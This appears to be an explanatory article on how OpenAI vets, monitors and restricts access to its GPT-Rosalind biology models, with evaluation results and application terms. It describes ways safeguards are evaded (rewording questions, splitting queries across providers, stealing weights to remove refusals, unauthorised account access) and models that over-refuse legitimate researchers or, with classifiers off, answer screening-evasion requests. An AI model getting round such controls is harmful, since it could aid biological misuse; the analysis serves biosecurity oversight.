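# Trusted access to specialised biology AI models: vetting, logging and audit

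## Why some biology models are released only to approved users

Trusted access means releasing an AI model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users or organisations that the developer has vetted. Some developers now use it for models that are strong in biology, because much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used for legitimate research or to cause harm. The leading example is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company offered the model to qualified enterprise customers in the United States in April 2026, and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. A laboratory must apply and pass a review to use it.

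The case for vetting is that a model's answers could give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and that a developer cannot tell such a person from a scientist by reading what they type. The evidence for the first claim is more mixed than the precautions might suggest, while the second is much better supported.

### Models that write text and models that write sequences

A biology reasoning model is a language model that answers questions, plans experiments and uses tools in the life sciences. A researcher might ask OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind to review the literature on a disease gene, look up the related proteins in public databases, interpret a set of results and draft the next experiment. OpenAI also supplies a plug-in that connects its models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) reports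 that Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's product lead, said at a press briefing that the model should help researchers cope with datasets too large for any one person to take in and with the division of biology into many specialised subfields.

By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-Rosalind beat the company's general model, GPT-5.4, on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a research benchmark. The clearest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for molecular cloning, which is routinely used to join pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that cells will copy). The cloning result is relevant to the laboratory evidence below.

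A biological design model learns from sequences or molecular structures and predicts or generates proteins or genomes. For example, AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of molecules, and Evo 2 generates DNA. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra distinguishes chatbots and agents from tools that produce sequences instead of text. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose whole genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*.

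The two kinds of model pose different safety risks because they differ in who can use their output. A design model's user must already know what to do with a sequence, since the model will not explain how to keep cells alive or why an experiment failed. A reasoning model can explain these things to a beginner. It can also operate other software, so it may help someone use a design model they could not have run alone. Controls on design models raise separate problems, since a request may contain no sentences that a developer could check for signs of intent.

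### The same question from two people

A public-health laboratory might ask which mutations make the COVID virus more transmissible so that it knows which variants to watch. Someone who wanted a more dangerous virus would ask the same question, perhaps in the same words. Many chatbots refuse to answer it, according to *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a TIME article reprinted by Jaano Junction. "Science research and making a bioweapon look very similar," says Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, in the article.

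More text from the sender does not necessarily reveal their purpose, because they can easily lie about it and because a dangerous project consists mostly of steps that are ordinary on their own. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem, although the team designed it for another purpose. Participants had to use a pipette accurately, grow human cells, assemble plasmids, produce a harmless virus that gene therapists use as a carrier, and measure RNA. New graduate students learn each of these tasks, but together the tasks model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

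A developer can refuse flagrantly harmful requests without knowing anything about the sender. Many other requests could come from either a researcher or an attacker, and a developer that judges them by their text alone must either turn away researchers or answer some attackers.

### Where a developer can act

The most direct measure is to train the model to refuse requests, which requires no second system and no stored data. Legitimate users also have questions refused, especially those whose work is closest to the danger. In a TIME article reprinted by Jaano Junction, James Diggans, vice president of policy and biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, calls the refusals "frustrating" but says, "I think it's the right thing to do." Refusal training misses requests that look harmless, whether they are harmless or have been reworded. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico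 Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards. The figure is self-reported and concerns models of 2025, but it gives little reason to think that refusals alone were enough.

Real-time blocking adds an automated check outside the model. The check is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, which examines the exchange and stops an unsafe answer before the user sees it. Because the classifier is separate, a developer can adjust it, or switch it off for a chosen customer, without retraining the model. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the classifiers off. A false alarm cuts off an answer in the middle of a researcher's legitimate work. An attacker can get past the classifier because each exchange may look innocent even when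 the whole project does not. Zhang and colleagues note that someone can also spread the questions over several companies' models, so that no single company's safeguards check the complete plan.

After-the-fact monitoring doesn't interrupt the researcher's work, because staff or software review stored or flagged activity only once the model has answered. A reviewer who can see weeks of use may also notice a pattern that no single exchange reveals. But review requires some record of the conversation, which raises confidentiality concerns for users such as drug companies, whose prompts may contain unpublished sequences. If the developer does not store a customer's prompts and answers, an arrangement called zero data retention, there is less to review. A reviewer also can't undo the harm of an answer already given, because the user still has the information after the developer closes the account.

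The remaining measure is to restrict who may use the model. It is the only one that starts from facts outside the conversation, such as whether an institution exists, what it studies and who supervises the work. Legitimate users must apply and wait, and some will never get in. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in the TIME article that "legitimate" is harder to define for researchers outside American institutions. Vetting also misses approved employees with bad intentions, stolen passwords and anything that changes after approval. By the time the article appeared in April 2026, unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. A developer can also vet only its own customers, and the same article cites an estimate by the research institute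 Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail proprietary ones by three to seven months.

Hindustan Times reports that RAND thinks that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI, and that several layers should work together. That seems right, but the layers also affect one another. Under trusted access, researchers agree to be vetted, and the developer can then refuse fewer of their requests because it knows who they are.

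### High, Critical and the first exception for researchers

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, to decide how strong its safeguards must be. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known threats. It reaches Critical capability if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. Models with High capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability must also have them during development.

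Evaluators now test whether AI models can automate laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) goes through OpenAI's published report on the tests and safeguards for GPT-6.2. In one exploratory test, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, with benign organisms standing in for dangerous ones.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* dates the activation of its stronger biological safeguards to that launch. OpenAI said at the time that it treated the model this way as a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

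In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, though it gives no figure for how many or how often. It created the programme to reduce that friction. Select institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI could ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI considered the intended use and signs of good governance, including biosafety and security controls. Approved institutions received more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocked answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks and continued to monitor for abuse.

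The programme changed which requests the model refused from a few vetted customers, but kept blocking and monitoring in place as further safeguards. It also favoured institutions that were already customers, a limit that has more to do with commerce than with biosafety.

### How much the models help a novice

OpenAI's High level is in effect a prediction about novices, and researchers have begun to test it. Language models help novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave difficult problems from eight sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, the novices with language models outperformed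 experts who had worked without them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Most of that advantage disappeared in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no training except in safety and in using language models. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The models' safety classifiers were off, so real-time blocking cannot explain the result.

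With only nine successes in all, the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. At the rates it observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures, unlike the main result, favoured the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded against 55.3% of the group without, a difference just short of significance, and the group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. A pooled analysis of the tasks, which the team added afterwards, put the gain on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

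The trial was easier than reality in some respects, since the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. But its most important limitation now is that it used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in November 2026. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the correct DNA fragments for the cloning task. Many of them had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a method and a combination of fragments that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

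That is a 41% success rate at the hands-on stage, compared with the 21% the older count would have suggested. The failures were therefore partly due to wrong advice from the models, not only to poor bench technique. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. This evidence calls for some caution, because the people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at bench work, and checking a newer model's advice is not the same as watching a novice follow it. Still, the errors were in the kind of cloning design on which OpenAI reports GPT-Rosalind's largest gain, so the null result of 2025 is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

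In a survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it gives some sense of how far a 1.4-fold gain is from one that would alarm people. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an insider's account of the trial, concludes that companies should build their safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Trials of this sort take months, and models change in the meantime.

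The same account calls for new study designs to measure how much models help experts. The lack of such measurements is the larger gap for trusted access, because an approved company employs people who can already keep cells alive and will often notice when a model recommends the wrong fragment. Trials with novices can help decide how strict the public version should be, but they offer little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model that refuses less.

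## GPT-Rosalind: fewer refusals for approved organisations

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind between April and October 2026. It made the June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by training a general model further on biology data. The October version, GPT-Rosalind-6, is reportedly the company's general model with a different refusal boundary, the line between the requests a model answers and those it declines. An organisation that passes the review for GPT-Rosalind-6 therefore gets fewer refusals from a model that other customers also use, rather than a model with extra biology training.

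### From research preview to general availability

OpenAI released the first version on 16 April as a research preview, an early release for customers to try before it sets a price. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, qualified enterprise customers in the United States could use it in ChatGPT, in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and through the API, which lets customers' own software send requests to a model. Each organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved users. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. On some tests, the model scored only slightly higher than OpenAI's general models. On BixBench, a public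 bioinformatics benchmark, OpenAI measured scores of 0.751 for GPT-Rosalind and 0.732 for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI then widened access in several steps. On 29 May it opened the model to vetted biodefence developers and to partners in the US government. The 5.5 update followed on 3 June, and OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes it as combining GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with stronger medicinal chemistry and genomics. The series left preview on 11 September, when eligible organisations worldwide could apply, and published prices took effect on 5 October. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. GPT-Rosalind-6 came out on 30 October, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the eligibility rules did not change.

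By then OpenAI's reviewers had to judge foreign companies, government bodies and university laboratories as well as large American firms. How well they judge matters because in June OpenAI had made the review its main protection against misuse of the model.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5: more biology training and no real-time blocking

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company made the model by further training GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, on data about beneficial life sciences work. The two models have comparable abilities outside biology. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and relied on trusted access "as the primary safeguard".

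OpenAI still trained GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it kept GPT-5.5's refusals of harmful cyber requests. The company reviews activity afterwards and imposes security duties by contract, but it left out the real-time blocking it uses on its more widely available models. This loosens controls further than the special access programme of July 2025, which kept blocking in place.

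The change removes the risk that a false alarm will cut off an answer to a legitimate researcher. It also helps an attacker inside an approved organisation, because only the model's own refusal can now stop a harmful answer before the user reads it. The system card contains no measurement of how reliably GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses the requests it is supposed to refuse, which is a serious omission when no automated check backs up those refusals.

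A later test of a different OpenAI model, the flagship released on 17 November, gives some idea of what can go wrong. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants with the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves) but different safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the classifiers outside the model, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would never have noticed the gap. Nothing suggests that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had the same fault, but if it did, its customers would have received answers to such requests.

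In return for these risks, researchers got a model somewhat better at their work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5. In genomics it scored 21.6% against 20.4%, and used about 30% less text to reach its answers. On LifeSciBench, a set of tasks from practising scientists, it scored 63.4% against 58.8%. The largest gain, from 55.8% to 63.2%, was on questions about how changing a laboratory protocol would affect the result. These scores leave out much of the effect of the refusal training, which lets researchers get answers to questions GPT-5.5 would have declined.

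### What the risk tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 measured

OpenAI also ran six tests of abilities that could contribute to harm. It compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 and with GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level of concern given in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | None |
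| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | None |
| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | None |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | None |
| Protein binding | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| DNA sequence design | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting, but its own figures show GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scoring lower on three tests. Two of the differences are tiny, with the ProtocolQA gap amounting to about one question out of 108. The virology gap is larger, at 2.5 points, and OpenAI says it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats.

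The clearest increase was on TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored nine points higher than GPT-5.5. Scientists with relevant doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had personally used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then invented three mistakes for each protocol and described the failed result, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. The protocols are not online, so a model cannot recall the answer. The test is fairly close to the help a struggling beginner would want.

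The biology training may have raised the score by making the model better at diagnosing mistakes, or GPT-5.5 may have declined some questions that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered. OpenAI gives no refusal counts for either model in the card, so readers cannot separate the two effects. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 made a similar gain on ordinary laboratory questions, which are less likely to provoke refusals, and greater willingness to answer did not raise its scores on ProtocolQA or virology. Both results favour the training explanation.

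The two design tests had explicit levels of concern, and the model scored far below both. In the protein test, OpenAI gave the model five candidate proteins meant to attach to the same spot on a target, only one of which had done so in experiments. The candidates had similar sequences, and the structure predictor AlphaFold 2 had rated all five as likely to bind, so the model had to notice something that the design software had missed. It had four attempts and could use a computer and a browser. OpenAI chose 50% as the level of concern because errors accumulate over the steps of a biological project, and a model that usually fails at one step would hold back the whole project.

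The score of 3.1% may understate what the model can do, because OpenAI did not tell it how many of the five proteins worked. Someone who knew that exactly one worked could pick it a fifth of the time by guessing.

In the DNA test, the model designed sequences to attract transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off. Prediction software scored the designs, and OpenAI compared them with those of Ledidi, a free program. The threshold for concern was an 80% win rate. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 won 13.6% of the time, so a user would usually do better with Ledidi.

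OpenAI classified the release as High in biology and chemistry, the same level as GPT-5.5, and judged it to be below Critical. Since the model did poorly on the design tests, the case for High must rest on the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, for which the card gives no numerical thresholds.

### GPT-Rosalind-6: the same weights as GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did not repeat the extra training for the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6. Infobae, citing the October system card, reports that the model uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026). OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who may use it.

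The same weights can produce different refusals because a model's behaviour also depends on the developer's instructions and settings. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes training that lets the company make refusals more conservative for users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI can therefore already adjust a single model's refusals for some users, at least by making them stricter. This makes the reported arrangement for GPT-Rosalind-6 technically unsurprising, though it does not establish that the model relies on the same mechanism.

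The new version scored much higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of useful work. According to Infobae, scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomics, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks from practising scientists. Each increase is several times larger than the June version's gain over GPT-5.5. If these figures are right, a newer general model improved results far more than the specialised training had, which would be a good reason to drop that training.

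However, the October figures are inconsistent with the June ones. On tasks from practising scientists, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% in its own card in June but 44.0% in the October comparison. Setting the new model's 61.3% beside the June figure would make it look slightly worse than GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Infobae notes that OpenAI used the largest reasoning budget it had tested and ran the genomics test in a configuration that customers do not get. Such choices can change scores substantially, and OpenAI may also have changed the tasks or the marking. The October scores can be compared with each other, but the two sets of figures should not be combined into a trend.

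The shared weights also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's marketing claims for the series. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that GPT-Rosalind offers deeper biological reasoning than the company's general-purpose models. That could be true of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but a version with Astra's weights could get such an advantage only from tools, settings or fewer refusals.

The model an approved laboratory receives is also powerful outside biology. OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology and chemistry but as Critical in cybersecurity, as it does GPT-6 Astra. It had rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as no more capable than GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. OpenAI learns little about how an organisation's staff might use a model with such cybersecurity capabilities if its review concentrates on the organisation's biology.

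It is less clear whether OpenAI restored real-time blocking for GPT-Rosalind-6. Infobae's account does not mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section headed "Model behavior and system safeguards", whereas the June card had one on boundaries within the model. The new heading suggests that OpenAI has put some safeguard outside the model, but not whether that safeguard blocks answers or only flags them.

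In the addendum, OpenAI also changed the set of risk tests. It kept the four on knowledge and troubleshooting and replaced the two on design with four others, which cover the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, the function of the human protein SHP2, how coronaviruses enter cells, and how plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria evolve together.

### How the treatment of refusals changes a risk score

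The biorisk knowledge test shows the effect of the new refusal boundary most clearly. OpenAI made the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has not published the questions, so models should not have seen them in training. The multiple-choice questions cover the five stages of creating a biological threat and focus on knowledge that people normally get only from colleagues or from doing the work. The model answers each question 32 times, and OpenAI marks its most frequent answer.

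Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, GPT-6 Astra 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 1.8%. With no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%.

The same answers can produce such different scores because there are different ways to count refusals. In a simplified example, a model answers 78 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 7. If refusals count as failures, it scores 78%. If they count as successes, it scores 85%. If the examiner leaves them out, it scores 84% (78 of 93). These numbers are close to the real ones for GPT-Rosalind-6, and whether that model falls above or below the threshold depends entirely on the counting rule.

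How to score refusals depends on what the score is for. Counting them as failures gives a reasonable estimate of what a user would get from the model as OpenAI offers it. But the High threshold concerns capability, which refusals can hide without removing. Someone might get round them by rewording a question, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes, so that its estimate includes ability that safety training may hide.

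The 85.0% figure is an upper limit and must overstate the model's ability a little, since the model would probably have got some of the declined questions wrong. But the conclusion that GPT-Rosalind-6 belongs above the 80% threshold looks sound. The model needs only 1.7 of the 6.7 points between the two scores to reach 80%. To stay below that, it would have to get about three-quarters of the declined questions wrong, which is roughly how blind guessing would do on a test with four options.

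Refusals also explain most of the gap between GPT-Rosalind-6, which scored 78.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63.3%. If the weights are the same, the biology version's higher score can't come from a better grasp of the subject. Dividing each score by the share of questions that the model did not refuse gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. This nearly eliminates the 15-point gap, as expected if the two versions differ mainly in what they decline. The calculation is only approximate, because the refusal rates probably cover individual attempts, while the scores use the most frequent answer from 32 attempts.

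GPT-Rosalind-6 refused about five times as many questions as its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so "fewer refusals" is accurate only in comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Some approved customers can use both Rosalind models and are in effect limited only by the older one's refusals, because a researcher who gets a refusal from the newer model can put the question to the older one.

These refusal rates don't predict how often a laboratory would meet refusals in its daily work, because the questions all concern creating biological threats. A team that studies cancer drugs would presumably meet far fewer. OpenAI also cautions that its tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm. After the adjustment for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High threshold in three of four evaluations, so OpenAI kept that classification.

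Tool access, like refusals, can change a test's result. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected the GPT-6 Astra card's score on World Class Bio, a test that SecureBio had run. It lowered the score from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web and the models in the comparison had not. Because the two models share weights, an outside test of Astra is also evidence about GPT-Rosalind-6, provided that the reader knows which tools and safeguards were switched on.

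### Research and Discovery

OpenAI now divides approved organisations into two tiers. The Research tier is for frontier biological work and includes GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which the help page calls GPT-6 Rosalind Research and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research. The Discovery tier is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature, analysing data, writing scientific code and planning experiments. Discovery users get GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with a separate set of safeguards. An organisation approved for Discovery must go through another review before moving up to Research.

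Even within Research, OpenAI offers the newest model only to a limited set of organisations. They can use it in Codex and in a ChatGPT feature called Work, but not in ordinary chat, and they need separate approval to use it through the API. In Enterprise workspaces, the model starts with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it is off by default.

OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Research users have the more capable model and do the more sensitive work. The company does not explain why, but there are at least two plausible reasons.

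Monitoring may make up for a lighter review. OpenAI examines organisations further before granting them Research access, so it should know more about their purpose and staff. If it admits Discovery customers on less information, it has more reason to monitor what they do.

Unusual activity may also be easier to recognise in Discovery. If an organisation is approved for literature reviews and data analysis, a series of detailed questions about making a virus more transmissible stands out. The same questions may be routine in a Research laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. A monitor strict enough to flag them there would raise many false alarms, and staff would have to examine confidential research to clear each one.

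Both explanations make sense as long as the Research review is accurate. If OpenAI approves the wrong organisation, or a trustworthy one employs someone with bad intentions, the wrong people get the more permissive service with lighter monitoring. OpenAI could reduce this problem by changing what Research monitoring checks instead of only making it lighter, for example by comparing activity with the project it approved. The help page does not give that detail, and "stricter" could mean anything from more sensitive alarms to more frequent human review.

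The division also means the June system card may no longer describe every user of the 5.5 model. OpenAI says Discovery has its own biological safeguards, but the help page does not list them. They might include the real-time blocking that the company left out in June.

### If the weights leaked, or an approved account did

A thief could gain access to GPT-Rosalind-6 by copying its weights or taking over an approved customer's account. Because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls, customers never hold the weights. A break-in at an approved laboratory would therefore normally expose only the account.

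A leak of the weights would be much worse. Anyone who had them could run the model on their own hardware, with no vetting or outside classifier, and could train it further to remove its remaining refusals. OpenAI could not withdraw the copy or monitor its use. Because GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra reportedly share their weights, a thief who stole Astra would get everything the biology review is meant to protect without having to target a biology customer, and would also get the model's cyber abilities.

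GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by contrast, had its own weights, so someone who stole GPT-5.5 would not have got the additional biology training, though OpenAI's tests suggest that they would have missed little. Sharing weights may also make them easier to protect, since OpenAI does not have to guard a separate biology model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company strengthened the protection of Astra's weights and restricted the networks and tools available to people working with the model. OpenAI took these measures because of concern about cybersecurity, but they also protect the biology version.

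An account leak would do less damage, because the intruder would still face the model's own refusals and OpenAI could close the account once someone noticed. Compared with an ordinary Astra customer, the intruder would gain roughly the answers that only approved accounts receive, which on the biorisk knowledge test means about one more question in five. The gain would be larger if approved accounts also lack real-time blocking. The leak could also harm the approved organisation by exposing any unpublished sequences and experimental plans in its workspace.

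Account leaks are probably much more likely than weight theft. OpenAI can concentrate its defences on the places where it keeps the weights, but every approved user has a password that someone might steal or share. The reported intrusion into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model earlier in the year involved unauthorised access, not stolen weights. Each new group OpenAI admits adds more users, and the damage from a stolen account depends heavily on how long it takes anyone to notice. An approved organisation can also leak access by building the model into a tool that outsiders use, which OpenAI forbids in both tiers.

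## OpenAI's application, its contract and partners that change

OpenAI itself checks who an applicant is and whether the organisation is genuine. It relies heavily on the customer's reports for most of what happens inside the laboratory, including who uses the model and why. This reliance matters more after approval, because projects, staff and owners change, and the customer is usually the first to know and sometimes the only one who does.

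### From the application to the first login

A company applies for GPT-Rosalind by submitting a form. According to OpenAI's help page, any verified member of the organisation with authority to represent it may apply. They describe the research and the intended use, and review the options for handling data. Applicants who used *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the research preview, also certified that their answers were accurate, then went through a government ID check and gave basic business information.

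OpenAI set out three admission principles in that form. The first is beneficial use, meaning legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit, such as better medicines, public health or biodefence. The second is governance and safety oversight, which requires the organisation to have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and one person accountable for safety. The third is controlled access. The organisation must give the model only to individuals with a defined, approved need, limit each person's access to what the work requires, and remove it promptly afterwards. It must also protect its accounts against takeover.

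These principles leave OpenAI's reviewers a lot of discretion. Almost any drug company could claim a clear public benefit, and a firm with one part-time safety officer could satisfy the wording on accountability as easily as one with a safety department. An outsider who knew the principles and read an application would struggle to predict the decision.

For applicants outside government, OpenAI adds business verification and compliance screening. According to the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, these checks help confirm that applicants are authentic and keep out those that are fraudulent, "insufficiently attributable" or otherwise unsuitable. An insufficiently attributable applicant is presumably one that OpenAI can't trace to identifiable people who would be accountable for it. These checks should be fairly good at stopping a fake laboratory, but they reveal little about whether a real laboratory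 employs someone with bad intentions.

After an application passes review, a verified owner or administrator of the organisation must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation before the organisation can use the model. This makes it harder for a scientist to commit an employer to obligations that nobody senior has seen, although in a small company the applicant and the owner may be the same person.

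After activation, the customer chooses the users. In an Enterprise workspace that uses custom roles, a workspace owner puts them in a group, creates a role with GPT-Rosalind switched on and assigns it to that group. Everyone else keeps a default role with the model switched off. Permissions add up across roles, so a scientist in two groups with access keeps it if an administrator switches the model off for only one of them. OpenAI warns customers about this on its help page. Someone who changes jobs within a company could easily keep access that nobody meant them to have.

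OpenAI therefore approves organisations, which then pick most of the individuals who get access. At Washington University in St. Louis, for example, WashU IT announced that it would provide GPT-Rosalind to the university's research community in a dedicated workspace, with sign-in instructions and guidance on responsible use. At an institution of that size, how well users are vetted depends on how well the university knows its researchers.

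### Companies, universities, governments and biodefence developers

Companies apply under an Enterprise or Business agreement. Since June 2026, OpenAI has also offered qualified organisations without an Enterprise account a workspace that it manages. Approval for a ChatGPT workspace does not extend to the API.

A laboratory at an American university can use the Rosalind Academic Plan if the university has no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI. The scientist who leads the laboratory (the principal investigator) or a designated lab lead applies and then controls who joins. The plan includes free seats but no API access. OpenAI warns that one laboratory's approval does not cover people in other departments, even if they have a university email address. Researchers at a university with an Enterprise agreement go through their administrator or OpenAI's account team instead.

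The Academic Plan puts a lot of responsibility on one scientist, the principal investigator. It runs on OpenAI's Business product, and OpenAI's Enterprise security and privacy arrangements do not automatically apply to it. University laboratories have a steady turnover of students and visitors, so the principal investigator may have to update the membership more often than a company manager would, probably with less administrative help.

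Government bodies have their own access route, which OpenAI limits to approved work in biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefence. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reports that OpenAI briefed the White House and several federal agencies before opening it in May. OpenAI already had a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department and deployments at three national laboratories. A little over a week before the launch, President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a government process for reviewing the most powerful models before release. The postponement left OpenAI to set its own terms for early government access, as Buntz observes, and the company now judges which agencies have a good enough reason to use the model.

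Developers of biodefence tools can apply to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* for free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API. OpenAI asks applicants who is involved, what they plan to do, when and where they will do it, and how others will get the results. The form also has sections on responsible use, biosecurity, security controls and the team's readiness. Academic groups, non-profits, small and medium-sized companies and government-affiliated teams from any country may apply.

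A separate tier lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biology. Its application page, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, directs anyone who needs the company's most capable biology models to the GPT-Rosalind form. The tier has much the same purpose as the special access programme of July 2025, but its application form and standard terms are public.

### The published terms, clause by clause

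Those terms are seven clauses that OpenAI adds to the customer's main service agreement. They cover the general models. GPT-Rosalind customers accept terms for their own programme, which may be stricter, so the seven clauses are a guide to OpenAI's approach but may not match what those customers sign.

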